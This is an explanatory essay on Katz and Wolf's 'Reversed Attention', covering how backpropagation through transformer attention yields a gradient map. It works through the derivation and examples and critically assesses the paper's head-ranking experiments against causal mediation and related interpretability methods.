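# Reversed Attention: Shahar Katz and Lior Wolf on the gradients of attention layers

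## How backpropagation through attention produces a second attention map

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a neural network built around attention layers. For each prompt, an attention layer computes tables of weights that set how much each word draws on each earlier word, and researchers have long studied these tables for clues about how models reach their answers. During training, an error signal travels back through the layer, from the model's answer towards its input, and the software computes another set of tables with the same shape.

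Shahar Katz and Lior Wolf, computer scientists at Tel Aviv University, named these second tables in *Reversed Attention* (2024). They set out to show that the tables can be read much like ordinary attention maps and reflect which parts of a model matter for a given answer. The final version appeared in April 2025 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

### The forward direction

A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector (a list of numbers). An attention layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head has its own four weight matrices and multiplies token i's vector by three of them to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. Roughly, the query describes what information would be useful at that position, the key describes what information the position offers, and the value is the information itself.

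Why have both queries and keys? Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, answers by trying the simpler design first. If each token had only one such vector, the score between two tokens would be the same in both directions, and relations between words are often lopsided. With separate queries and keys, the score of token i on token j can differ from the score of j on i. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, scaled down by the square root of their length d, which engineers call the head dimension:

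s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d

The causal mask sets every score with j greater than i to minus infinity, because a model learning to predict the next token must not have access to later tokens. Softmax then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row. This gives the forward attention, A, a lower triangular matrix in which each row sums to 1. The first token can attend only to itself, so that weight is 1.

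The head uses row i of A to mix the values, o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Its fourth matrix, the output matrix W_o, maps this mixture back to the full width of the model. The layer sums the results from all its heads and adds the total to the residual stream, the running vector for each token that passes from layer to layer.

### The backward direction

The training loss measures how wrong the model was. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token chosen as the correct output, which Katz and Wolf call the editing target. The loss is about 1.61 if that probability is 0.2, and zero if it is 1.

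Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the network, one layer at a time. At each layer it passes back an error signal, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output (the papers call it the vector-Jacobian product, or VJP). For every number in the output, the error signal gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose. At the very end of the model, the entry for each vocabulary token is its predicted probability, with 1 subtracted for the target token. If the target has a probability of 0.2, its entry is −0.8, while a wrong token with a probability of 0.5 has an entry of +0.5. To carry the signal back past a weight matrix, the software multiplies it by the transpose of that matrix.

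The error signal also gives the gradient of the weights. Suppose a layer computes z = xW, and the error signal for z is δ. The gradient of W is then the outer product of x and δ, a table whose entry in row a and column b is x_a times δ_b. A prompt of n tokens has n inputs and n error signals, so the gradient is the sum of n outer products, one per token.

Gradient descent multiplies this gradient by a small learning rate η and subtracts the result from W. After an update from a single token, the layer's output for the same x moves by −η‖x‖²δ, directly against the error signal. Katz and Wolf base their whole interpretation on this fact, since it lets them treat an error signal as a description of what training does to a vector. The description is somewhat less exact when the prompt has several tokens, because the other tokens' updates also shift each token's output, in proportion to the dot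 product of their inputs.

### Backward Lens

Katz and Wolf had already analysed gradients in this way in *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), which studied the MLP layers, the two-matrix blocks that alternate with attention in a transformer. They proved that the gradient of any weight matrix has rank at most n, the number of tokens in the prompt, because it is a sum of n outer products, each of rank at most 1. Even a huge gradient matrix can therefore be written as n pairs of vectors. One vector in each pair has the right length for the logit lens, a technique that multiplies an internal vector by the model's final decoding matrix to find the vocabulary tokens closest to it. In their example, they edit a model to answer "Paris" to the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for". The gradient of the first MLP matrix projects to "team", which is information the layer received during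 the forward pass, and the gradient of the second relates to the new target. They call this pattern "imprint and shift". The update adds or subtracts copies of the layer's own inputs in the first matrix, which changes how strongly the same input will activate each neuron next time, and it shifts the output of the second matrix towards the embedding of the target. *Backward Lens* explicitly left out the attention module, which *Reversed Attention* studies.

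### Deriving the matrix

Take one head, and let δ_i be the error signal that arrives from the residual stream at the attention layer's output for token i. It first passes back through the output matrix:

e_i = δ_i W_oᵀ

This vector has the same length as the head's values. It is the gradient of the loss with respect to the mixture o_i.

Now ask what would happen to the loss if the weight A_ij rose slightly. The mixture would contain a little more of v_j, so the loss would change at the rate

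E_ij = e_i · v_j

A positive entry means that extra weight on token j would make the answer worse. Katz and Wolf point out how much this table resembles the raw scores of the forward pass. Both consist of dot products, taken between error signals and values in this table and between queries and keys in the forward pass.

The weights cannot move independently, however, because softmax forces each row to sum to 1. If the score of token j goes up, A_ij rises at the rate A_ij(1 − A_ij), and the weight of every other token k in the row falls at the rate A_ij A_ik. Multiply each of these changes by its entry in E, add them up, and most of the terms collapse into a single average:

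∂L/∂s_ij = A_ij (E_ij − m_i), where m_i = Σ_k A_ik E_ik

Here L is the loss and m_i is the mean of row i of E, weighted by attention. What counts is whether token j is worse or better than the mixture the head already produces, which is why Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, who derive the same expression, call the bracket with its sign flipped an "advantage". One factor remains. The score is the query-key product divided by √d, so the gradient with respect to the product itself is

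R_ij = A_ij (E_ij − m_i) / √d

This is Reversed Attention.

The error signals for the queries and keys come directly from R. Query i affects the loss only through its products with the keys, so its error signal is Σ_j R_ij k_j, or, for all tokens together, R times the matrix of keys. Key j is multiplied with the queries of its own token and every later token, so its error signal is Σ_i R_ij q_i, or R transposed times the matrix of queries. R therefore mixes keys into error signals for queries, and queries into error signals for keys, just as A mixes values into outputs. This is one of four similarities to forward attention that lead Katz and Wolf to call R an attention map. Outer products of the error signals with the layer's inputs then give the gradients of the query and key weight matrices.

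For the value matrix, the error signal at v_j is Σ_i A_ij e_i, which uses the forward attention A instead of R.

### One row by hand

Suppose the third token of a prompt has attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its row of E is (1, −1, 0). The weighted mean is 0.6 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.3. The head dimension is 64, so the last step divides by √64 = 8.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
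| Forward attention A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| E minus the mean | 0.7 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| A × (E minus the mean) | 0.42 | −0.39 | −0.03 |
| R | 0.0525 | −0.04875 | −0.00375 |

The error signal of the third query is therefore 0.0525 k_1 − 0.04875 k_2 − 0.00375 k_3. Gradient descent subtracts it, so the query moves away from the first key and towards the second. This row also contributes −0.04875 q_3 to the error signal of the second key, and subtracting that moves the key towards the third query. Both moves raise the score between the third query and the second key. Training therefore pulls a query and a key together when their entry in R is negative and pushes them apart when it is positive.

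Katz and Wolf are inconsistent about what the sign of a score means. In the text of their first worked example, they write that positive scores shift the weights towards the queries and keys that produced them, which is backwards. In the caption to their diagram of the update, they correctly write that a query and a key with a negative score move towards one another, as the formula implies.

Token 3's entry in E is 0, so a little extra weight on it, taken by itself, would neither help nor harm. Its entry in R is still slightly negative, because the current mixture is harmful on average (0.3) and a harmless token is better than that average.

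Subtracting the unscaled row (0.42, −0.39, −0.03) directly from the three scores would, after softmax, change the weights to roughly 0.42, 0.47 and 0.11, and the second token would overtake the first in weight. Training cannot adjust scores individually because it changes the query and key matrices, which every token in every prompt shares.

### Three properties

Katz and Wolf state that R is lower triangular, like A. This is because the formula multiplies every entry by the matching entry of A, and the causal mask sets A's entries above the diagonal to zero.

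Katz and Wolf do not mention that every row of R sums to 0, but the proof is short. The terms A_ij E_ij add up to m_i, and so do the terms A_ij m_i, because the weights sum to 1, so their difference is 0. In the example, 0.42 − 0.39 − 0.03 = 0. This makes sense because adding the same constant to every score in a row leaves the softmax weights, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Katz and Wolf list row-wise normalisation among the features that R shares with A, but the resemblance is loose, because a row of A contains positive weights that sum to 1, whereas any nonzero row of R must contain both positive and negative entries. Some negative entries on a map may therefore be there only because attending to another token in the row raises the loss. The first row is always zero because the first token can attend only to itself.

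The last property also follows from the formula, though the paper doesn't state it as a general rule. R is close to zero wherever A is close to zero, and it is close to zero across an entire row when nearly all of that row's attention is on one token. The mean m_i then almost equals the favoured token's own entry in E, so the bracket for that token is close to zero, and the other tokens' entries are small because their weights are tiny. If E stays at (1, −1, 0) but the attention changes to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the row before scaling shrinks from (0.42, −0.39, −0.03) to about (0.03, −0.02, −0.01). The second token would still help as much as before, but softmax is nearly flat at that point, so a small change in the scores hardly changes the weights.

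This matters in practice because many heads put nearly all their attention on the first token of the prompt, a pattern called an attention sink. Katz and Wolf show one such head in OPT-350m whose Reversed Attention map looks blank, and they conclude that the head "barely undergoes any update". That conclusion holds for the query and key matrices but doesn't follow for the value and output matrices. The value matrix receives its error signal through A, so a sink head passes e_i back to the first token's value at almost full strength. The gradient of the output matrix is a sum of outer products of the mixtures o_i with the signals δ_i. Neither gradient depends on R, so a blank map shows that gradient descent is barely changing where the head attends, but not whether it is changing the information the head carries from those tokens.

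A row can also be zero because no error signal reaches it. Deng, Fan and Li (2026) use this in *LazyFlash* to speed up training. They skip most of the backward computation for blocks of tokens with small error signals, since those blocks contribute little to any gradient. On a single prompt, all rows but one can be zero. Suppose the loss depends only on the prediction after the last token. In the final transformer block, the earlier tokens still influence that prediction through their keys and values, but their attention outputs don't affect it. The error signals for those outputs are zero, so every row of R except the last is exactly zero.

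### A quantity that training software already computes

None of this arithmetic was new in 2024. In the notation of the engineers who write attention software, P stands for the attention weights, S for the scores, and a "d" in front of a letter for the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The appendix to *FlashAttention* (2022), which introduced a fast and exact way to compute attention on graphics processors, contains a full derivation of

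dS_ij = P_ij (dP_ij − D_i)

This is the formula for R without the final division by √d. The appendix also shows that the row mean equals the dot product of the head's output o_i with its error signal e_i, so the software can compute it without going through the whole row. Dao (2023), in *FlashAttention-2*, writes the entire backward pass as five equations, the third of which gives dS. Boué (2025) derived the same result by hand. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, still compute dS this way for Nvidia's Blackwell chips and apply the scale factor afterwards, when they form the gradients of the queries and keys. In their notation, R is dS/√d.

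So any program that trains a transformer by backpropagation through standard attention computes Reversed Attention for every head at every step, but it seldom keeps the result. A full table has n² entries, or about 67 million per head for a text of 8,192 tokens, and FlashAttention saves memory by computing dS one small block at a time without storing the whole table. Anyone who wants to look at R has to use a plainer implementation or rebuild the table from A, the values and the error signal. Either option takes little memory or computation for the prompts of a dozen or so tokens that Katz and Wolf use as examples.

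Katz and Wolf say their derivation fills a gap in the literature and that, as far as they can ascertain, they are the first to "identify, visualize, and explore" the backward pass through these maps. The formula, at least, already appears in the 2022 appendix, which weakens the claim to "identify". Their contribution is to study the matrix dS itself, which the engineers treat as an intermediate result to compute as fast as possible. Katz and Wolf plot it, use its size to rank heads, and add it to the attention of a running model in a method they call attention patching.

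### What the derivation leaves out

Katz and Wolf simplify the model by omitting the layer norms, which rescale the vectors between layers. They argue that layer norms contribute relatively little to the gradients and sit in different places in different architectures. They also omit sparse attention and rotary position encoding, which marks each token's position by rotating its query and key before the two are multiplied.

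Leaving layer norms and rotary encoding out of the derivation makes little difference to R, because the steps from e_i to R_ij involve only the output matrix, the values and the attention weights. Software still differentiates through every layer norm on the way when it computes the error signal that arrives at the head. Rotary encoding changes only the last step, where R times the rotated keys gives the error signals of the rotated queries, and undoing the rotation gives those of the original queries. Katz and Wolf accordingly experiment on two models with rotary encoding, Llama2-7B and GPT-J, as well as on GPT-2 and OPT, which fit the derivation more closely.

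## What the maps show on single prompts

Katz and Wolf show how to read Reversed Attention using two short prompts where a reader can guess what a sensible map looks like. For each prompt, they choose an editing target, run a backward pass without changing any weights, and look at heads with a large Reversed Attention norm (the overall size of a head's R matrix).

### The cherry tomato

The first prompt is "Cherry tomato is a type of", the model is GPT2-small, and the target is "tomato", which already appears in the prompt. Katz and Wolf first plot the size of both maps for every head. Many heads have a large forward map but only a few have a large R, and the two sizes don't seem to be correlated. Softmax partly explains this contrast, because it makes every row of A sum to 1. This keeps the forward map from being close to zero, while R can shrink to zero.

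They then examine head 2 of layer 11, which has the second-largest R in the model. Its forward attention goes mostly to the first token, a newline before the sentence. Its R is almost empty apart from the row for "of", the last token, where the column for "tomato" stands out. Gradient descent would pull the query for "of" towards the key for "tomato" and away from the key for the newline. When Katz and Wolf change the target to "cherry", the same head has one of the largest R maps, but now the column for "Cherry" stands out.

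The row is expected if Katz and Wolf number GPT2-small's twelve layers from zero, as the standard software does. Layer 11 is then the last layer, where only the final row of R can be nonzero.

Each entry E_ij in the column is the dot product of δ_i, the error signal from the residual stream, and v_j W_o, which is what the head would add to the residual stream if it put all its attention on token j. So a negative entry for "tomato" means the head would make the answer "tomato" more likely by attending more to that token. The entry depends on the head's value and output matrices as well as on the loss.

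The newline can get a high positive entry just because it already has most of the attention. Suppose the row for "of" puts 0.8 of its attention on the newline, 0.1 on "tomato" and 0.1 on one other token, and that E is 0, −1 and 0 for the three. The weighted mean is −0.1, and the entries of R before scaling are 0.08, −0.09 and 0.01. Attending to the newline does no harm in itself, but it gets nearly all of the positive score because it has most of the weight that "tomato" would need.

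### Italy and France

The second prompt is "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of". GPT2-xl, a larger model with 1,200 heads, continues it with "Florence". When Katz and Wolf use "Florence" as the target, the head with the largest R has a map that would strengthen attention to "Italy" and weaken attention to "France". (A target that the model already favours still produces a map, because its probability is below 1.)

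They then try two other targets and look at head 8 of layer 30, whose forward attention is fairly high on both "France" and "Italy". With "Paris" as the target, gradient descent would raise the score between the last token and "France" and lower the score for "Italy". With "Rome", it would do the reverse. The forward attention map is the same in both cases because the target is used only after the forward pass.

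This comparison is better evidence than either map alone. Switching from "Rome" to "Paris" changes only the entries for those two words in the error signal at the model's output. Once the forward pass is fixed, the rest of the backward pass is linear in that signal. Subtracting the "Rome" map from the "Paris" map therefore cancels the contributions of all other vocabulary tokens and leaves the map for a loss that rewards the model only for scoring "Paris" above "Rome".

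OPT-350m, a model from a different family, answers "Rome" to the same prompt. With "Paris" as the target, head 5 of layer 22 has the largest R of the model's 384 heads, and this R would also strengthen attention to "France" and weaken attention to "Italy".

The preprint's prose is wrong about the signs in more than one place. When the target is "Paris", the appendix gives "Italy" a positive score and "France" a negative one, and Katz and Wolf conclude that the query moves towards "France", which agrees with the formula. When the target is "Rome", the appendix gives "Paris" a negative score and "Rome" a positive one, although neither word is in the prompt. If Katz and Wolf meant "France" and "Italy", the signs are the same as before, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Under the formula, the token that gains attention has the negative entry, so that token is "Italy" when the target is "Rome".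 By the same rule, "tomato" has a negative entry in the first example.

I find these examples persuasive as illustrations, but

 there are only six combinations of model, prompt and target. Katz and Wolf chose prompts with an obvious cue in them and selected the heads after seeing the norms. They don't count how often, over many prompts, the most negative entry falls on the relevant word.

### Better than the average token

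In these maps "France" gains roughly what "Italy" loses, and reinforcement learning offers a way to interpret this. Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, treats a row of attention weights as a policy, meaning the probabilities with which an agent picks its actions. Each token is an action. Its utility u_j is the rate at which the loss would fall if the token got more weight, which is −E_ij. Litman proves that the gradient for the query-key product is

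−(A_ij / √d)(u_j − ū_i)

where ū_i is the average utility under the current weights. This is R, including the division by √d. The bracket is the advantage that Agarwal and colleagues also derive. A token gains attention when its value would reduce the loss by more than the current average, so "France" doesn't have to be a good source of the answer "Paris". It only has to be better than the mixture of tokens the head already uses.

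Litman also points out that the formula has the form of REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the average reward as a baseline, and calls the result a "sophisticated and rational Optimal Control strategy". The praise is overstated. A REINFORCE agent samples actions and learns the rewards of only those it tries, so subtracting a baseline reduces the noise from sampling. Attention has no such noise because it computes the utility of every token at once, and the average appears in its formula because softmax weights have to sum to 1.

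Values also change during training, and Agarwal and colleagues describe a feedback loop between them and the attention weights. If a token's value helps a query, the query's attention to it rises. The query's error signal then has more influence on that value, so gradient descent moves the value further against the signal. This makes the value even more helpful, and attention rises again. In the row worked out by hand earlier, a step on the scores raised the second token's weight from 0.3 to about 0.47. If the error signal stayed the same, the second token's value would receive 0.3 times that signal in the first step and 0.47 times in the next.

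R covers only the attention half of this loop. In the tomato example, training could also make "tomato" more likely by changing what the head takes from the newline, and the R map wouldn't show that change.

Agarwal and colleagues compare the loop to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. The attention weights correspond to the assignments and the values to the centres. They present this only as an analogy, because training doesn't maximise a likelihood over the values and nothing guarantees an improvement each round. Their analysis also covers only a single head, without residual connections or layer norms, and assumes small steps of plain gradient descent.

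In one of their experiments, a one-head model learns to predict the next symbol in a random sequence with eight possible symbols. When they made the learning rate for the values ten times higher than for the other weights, the model needed about 430 steps to reach the loss that ordinary training reached in 1,000. But ordinary training used the lower rate throughout, so the speed-up may come from larger steps rather than anything specific to expectation-maximisation.

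### When the map is blank

The blank OPT-350m map belongs to head 1 of layer 20, which has the eleventh-largest R of the model's 384 heads. It looks blank because Katz and Wolf plot it on the colour scale of the top head. The 373 heads ranked below it have smaller R maps, so at most ten heads would show any pattern on that scale.

This head attends only to the first token. Katz and Wolf suggest that such an attention sink is a default state for a head whose function the prompt doesn't activate. That's plausible, since softmax forces a head to put its attention somewhere even when no token is useful. But the formula makes R small for any sink head, so the blank map isn't independent evidence for their suggestion.

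Dividing by √d is meant to make this kind of saturation less likely. Litman explains that if the components of queries and keys were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot products would have variance d, and the division would reduce the scores' variance to 1. Trained queries and keys aren't random in this way, and sink heads still saturate.

A map can also be blank because the tokens a head attends to are equally useful. Agarwal and colleagues argue that training tends towards this state, in which the advantages even out and attention stops changing while the values continue to improve. They recommend plotting E, and E minus its weighted mean, without multiplying by A. For a sink head, these plots would show any token that would help but gets almost no attention. For a head whose tokens are all equally useful, the second plot would be flat. With Katz and Wolf's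 maps, readers need the forward map to distinguish the two cases, and even then they can't tell whether a sink head is missing a useful token.

### From the map to the update

Training changes the scores only through the shared query and key matrices. Suppose only row i of R is nonzero, and write x_j for the layer's input at token j. After one small step of size η on the query and key matrices, with the inputs held fixed, the product changes by approximately

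Δ(q_i · k_j) ≈ −η Σ_l R_il (‖x_i‖² k_l · k_j + ‖q_i‖² x_l · x_j)

The first term comes from the change in the query, and the second from the change in the key. Each token's entry in R therefore affects the scores of all tokens with similar keys or similar inputs.

This matters for a pair like "Italy" and "France". Suppose their entries are equal and opposite and all other entries are zero. Suppose also that their two keys have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, as do their two inputs. The two contributions then mostly cancel, and the score for "France" rises by only a tenth as much as it would if the similarities were zero. The map would look just as clear in either case. Katz and Wolf show maps from before any update, so their examples don't show how much of the indicated change a training step would produce.

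Katz and Wolf also caution that an R map "does not necessarily elucidate the function served by this attention head". It shows how gradient descent would repurpose the head for a chosen answer, and the head may be doing something quite different when the model runs.

### Attention as explanation

Katz and Wolf present R partly as a response to doubts about whether forward attention explains a model's behaviour. They cite *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), in which Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that it often doesn't. Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, an older design than the transformer. In these networks, attention weights agreed only weakly with gradient-based measures of which words mattered, and the researchers could often substitute very different weights while barely changing the prediction.

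Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for substitute weights separately for each example, without showing that a trained model could produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

R avoids part of the original problem because it measures how the loss responds to changes in attention. If all the tokens in a row have values with the same effect on the loss, R is zero however unevenly the head attends to them, and small changes to the attention weights make no difference to the loss. But R describes only small changes, while Jain and Wallace made large ones. A version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, since R gives each score its own gradient, as if training could adjust it separately. R can also show how to make "Paris"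 more likely without explaining why the model said "Rome".

Katz and Wolf have since co-written *TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026), which gives a more direct account of the forward pass. *TensorLens* cites Reversed Attention as an example of model editing and intervention, and builds a single forward map of the whole transformer. For a given prompt, it holds fixed everything that makes the model nonlinear: the attention weights, the layer-norm scale factors, and the ratio of output to input at each activation function. Every layer is then linear, and multiplying these linear operations together gives one large table that links each component of each input vector to each component of each output vector.

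The full table has about 9.7 billion entries for 128 tokens with 768 components each, so Atad and colleagues collapse it to one number for each pair of tokens. One version gives each input token's contribution to the score of a chosen output token, and these contributions add up to that score, apart from bias terms. This version could be used to compare "Paris" and "Rome" without a backward pass.

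Atad and colleagues tested the maps by hiding input tokens in order of importance and measuring how much the model's final internal representation changed. On BERT, a model that processes text in both directions, their best version scored 0.158, while all older ways of combining attention maps scored below 0.09. The results were less clear for several models that predict the next token, the kind Katz and Wolf study. Atad and colleagues suggest that such models rely mostly on nearby text, which may make the test less informative.

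TensorLens takes the attention weights as given and traces what the model does with them. It leaves out how those weights depend on the queries and keys, whereas R is the gradient through that step.

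## Ranking attention heads by the size of their maps

Katz and Wolf chose which maps to show by their norm, assuming that heads with a large Reversed Attention norm matter for the answer. They checked this assumption with a perturbation test on GPT2-xl, OPT-1.3B, GPT-J and Llama2-7B.

### Switching the heads back on

To test a ranking, Katz and Wolf first switch off every attention head, which leaves the model performing poorly. They then restore the heads in ranked order, measuring accuracy as they go. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of heads restored. A ranking scores 0.05 if accuracy stays at 0 until 90% of the heads are back and then climbs in a straight line to 1, and 0.95 if accuracy climbs in a straight line to 1 over the first 10% and stays there.

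Each of the 21 tasks is a set of short pairs that share a relation, such as countries and their capitals. Fifteen come from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), by Eric Todd and colleagues, and rely on in-context learning. The prompt never states the relation, so the model has to infer it from solved examples placed before the question. Without examples, a prompt containing only the name "Lou Gehrig" doesn't indicate that the expected answer is "baseball", and every ranking scores 0 on that task. The other six tasks use natural-language templates from Evan Hernandez and colleagues that state the relation, as in "Lou Gehrig plays the sport of".

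For each task, Katz and Wolf hold out a third of the pairs to measure accuracy and use 25 of the others to rank the heads. They run a backward pass on each of the 25 and average the norm of each head's R. This average gives more weight to examples the model gets wrong, because R is proportional to the error signal, which shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1.

### Causal mediation and its cost

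The main alternative is causal mediation, which measures a head's importance by altering its output and seeing how the model's answer changes. Katz and Wolf try two versions. One sets the head's output to zero, and the other, taken from *Function Vectors*, replaces it with the head's average output over a few other examples. Their main tables use the zeroing version, and so do the scores below unless the text mentions both. They also rank heads at random, by position in the model, and by the norm of the forward attention map.

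Reversed Attention takes far less compute than causal mediation, which needs a separate forward pass for every head on each example. To rank GPT2-xl's 1,200 heads on 25 examples, causal mediation needs 30,000 forward passes, while Reversed Attention needs 25 forward passes and 25 backward passes. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so Reversed Attention uses about 400 times less compute in total.

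### Scores

The table gives selected scores on in-context tasks. In the antonym task the model must give the opposite of a word, and in the present-past task it must put a verb into the past tense.

| Model and task | Solved examples | Random | Last layer first | Causal mediation | Forward attention, largest first | Forward attention, smallest first | Reversed Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
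| GPT2-xl, antonym | 1 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| GPT2-xl, antonym | 5 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| GPT2-xl, present-past | 10 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| GPT-J, present-past | 10 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Llama2-7B, country-capital | 5 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Llama2-7B, present-past | 10 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

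On GPT2-xl, causal mediation scores higher on most in-context tasks when the prompt has one solved example, sometimes by a wide margin (0.64 against 0.10 for capitalising a word). With five examples, Reversed Attention is ahead on most of them, though present-past remains an exception even with ten. Katz and Wolf write in their appendix that Reversed Attention falls behind only when there are no examples, but by their own scores it also trails on most tasks with one. Many of the gaps are small and the tables have no error bars, so a lead of 0.32 to 0.27 on a single task doesn't mean much.

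On the natural-language questions, asked without examples, the results depend on the model. Reversed Attention does better than causal mediation on five of the six tasks with Llama2-7B. With GPT-J it does better on one, ties on another and does worse on four, and with GPT2-xl it does worse on all six. Katz and Wolf say that Reversed Attention does better on larger models that were already accurate. Size doesn't explain the difference well, since GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and Llama2-7B has only slightly more.

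Causal mediation has a clear advantage when the model often answers wrongly. Llama2-7B gets only 40% of the capitalisation prompts right without solved examples, yet causal mediation scores 0.52 on them, while Reversed Attention scores 0.16. For accuracy to average 0.52 along the curve, it must rise above 0.4 somewhere, so the model must do better with some of its heads switched off. Causal mediation can identify these harmful heads, because zeroing them improves the answer, and leave them until last. Reversed Attention ranks heads by a norm, which has no sign, so a harmful head can rank as high as a helpful one.

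Katz and Wolf also test each ranking in reverse. When they restore the heads with the smallest Reversed Attention norms first, the scores are near zero on most tasks and never exceed 0.14. This fits their assumption, but an ordering that ignores the norms can score as low. On Llama2-7B, restoring the heads in order from the first layer to the last gives a score of 0.05 on present-past with ten examples, the same as the reversed ranking.

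### Why causal mediation does so badly on Llama2-7B

Reversed Attention looks strongest on Llama2-7B, where it beats causal mediation on all fifteen in-context tasks with ten examples. Restoring the heads from the last layer to the first, which requires no measurement, also beats causal mediation on all fifteen. On at least eight of these tasks, both versions of causal mediation score below a random order, whichever direction Katz and Wolf run them in, so beating causal mediation here is little evidence for Reversed Attention.

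Katz and Wolf don't explain this failure. One possibility is that several heads do the same job, so zeroing any one barely changes the answer and all of them look unimportant. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports signs of such redundancy in translation models. The measurement also doesn't match the test, because causal mediation alters one head while all the others are working, whereas the perturbation test adds heads to a model that has few or none. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) warns of a similar mismatch in its own experiments, which estimate the effect of changing one head and then remove heads in growing sets. It relies on the removals to judge how much the heads matter for behaviour.

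Katz and Wolf may have made things worse by leaving out causal mediation's effects at the prompts' "last tokens". The phrase is ambiguous, but if it means the final token before the answer, they excluded the position where the model makes its prediction. In the last layer, that is the only position whose attention output can affect the answer.

The last-layer-first order also does well, so some of Reversed Attention's score may come from depth alone if large norms tend to occur late in the model. They did in two of the single-prompt examples, where the high-norm heads were in layer 11 in GPT2-small, which has 12 layers, and layer 22 in OPT-350m, which has 24. Reversed Attention beats the last-layer-first order in most of the few-shot results, so depth can't explain its whole score, but Katz and Wolf don't measure how much depth contributes.

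### The forward-attention baseline

In the main tables, Katz and Wolf restore the heads with the largest forward attention norms first. This ranking looks useless because it usually scores below a random order, and they take this as support for the view that forward attention explains little.

The appendix also tests the opposite order, with the smallest maps first, which does much better. On Llama2-7B's country-capital task with five examples, the score rises from 0.07 to 0.58, slightly above the 0.56 for Reversed Attention. On the six natural-language questions without examples, the flipped forward ranking scores higher than Reversed Attention on three and lower on the rest. For causal mediation, the main tables use the better of the two directions, which the appendix labels as reversed. There is a reasonable case for treating the two methods differently. Zeroing a helpful head has a negative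 effect, so the most negative effects should come first, whereas nobody would expect in advance that small attention maps mark important heads. Still, someone who read only the main tables would underestimate how much information the forward maps contain.

Katz and Wolf don't explain why a small forward norm would be a good sign, so the explanation here is an inference from the arithmetic. Every row of A sums to 1, so the sum of its squares is largest when all the weight is on one token and smallest when the weight is evenly spread. For a prompt of 12 tokens, a head that always attends to the first token has a norm of √12, or about 3.5, while a head that spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens has a norm of about 1.8. The most concentrated heads therefore have the largest norms, and attention sinks are a very common kind of concentrated head. If sink heads are mostly idle on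 a given prompt, restoring them first does little to raise the early part of the curve.

Reversed Attention puts the same heads near the bottom, because R is close to zero when attention is saturated. Part of its success could therefore come from ranking sinks low, which the flipped forward ranking does without needing a backward pass or a correct answer. The flipped ranking is the fairer baseline for judging what the error signal adds. On GPT2-xl's present-past task with ten examples, Reversed Attention scores much higher than the flipped ranking (0.69 against 0.41). On Llama2-7B with ten examples, it leads on all fifteen in-context tasks, but usually by less, as in country-capital (0.57 against 0.48).

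### Where a head looks and what it writes

A saturated head may still do important work, since it may put nearly all its attention on one token because that token is the right one. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a forum post, separates the two jobs of an attention layer. The QK circuit (queries and keys) finds the positions that contain relevant information, and the OV circuit (outputs and values) transforms that information. The post identifies heads in a range of models whose OV circuit maps a word to its opposite, such as "hot" to "cold".

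Suppose such a head puts 98% of its attention on "hot" when the model has to produce "cold". Its R is tiny because there is hardly any attention left to move, so it ranks near the bottom even if the answer depends on it. *Function Vectors* gives a reason to take this seriously for the in-context tasks. Using causal mediation, Todd and colleagues found a handful of heads involved in many of these tasks. The summed outputs of such heads form a vector that represents the task, and inserting it into an unrelated prompt can make the model produce an antonym or a translation. These heads affect the answer through their outputs, which the norm of R doesn't measure directly.

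The backward pass does contain a measure of it. Switching a head off changes its mixture o_i to zero for every token, so a first-order estimate of the change in the loss is

ΔL ≈ −Σ_i e_i · o_i = −Σ_i m_i

Here m_i is the row mean from the derivation of R. The formula for R subtracts m_i from every entry in the row, which removes the quantity that estimates the effect of zeroing the head. For the antonym head, R is almost zero while m_i can be strongly negative, which would mean that zeroing the head raises the loss. The sign of the estimate can also separate helpful heads from harmful ones. However, the estimate is a linear approximation, so it may be inaccurate for a change as large as zeroing a head.

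### Other gradient-based methods

Katz and Wolf concede that other rankings, especially gradient-based ones, could match or beat theirs, but they test no other gradient-based method. They say they wanted to show that R agrees with an established method, and they chose causal mediation because it is widely used. Still, their comparison omits the methods closest to their own in the amount of computation required.

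The simplest of these are gradient-based importance scores, such as the estimate above. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, describes the general method, which is to take the gradient of a chosen quantity with respect to a head's output and combine the gradient and the output into a single number. The survey recommends these scores for narrowing down a large set of candidates with little compute, and notes that researchers usually follow them with causal tests to confirm that the selected components drive the behaviour.

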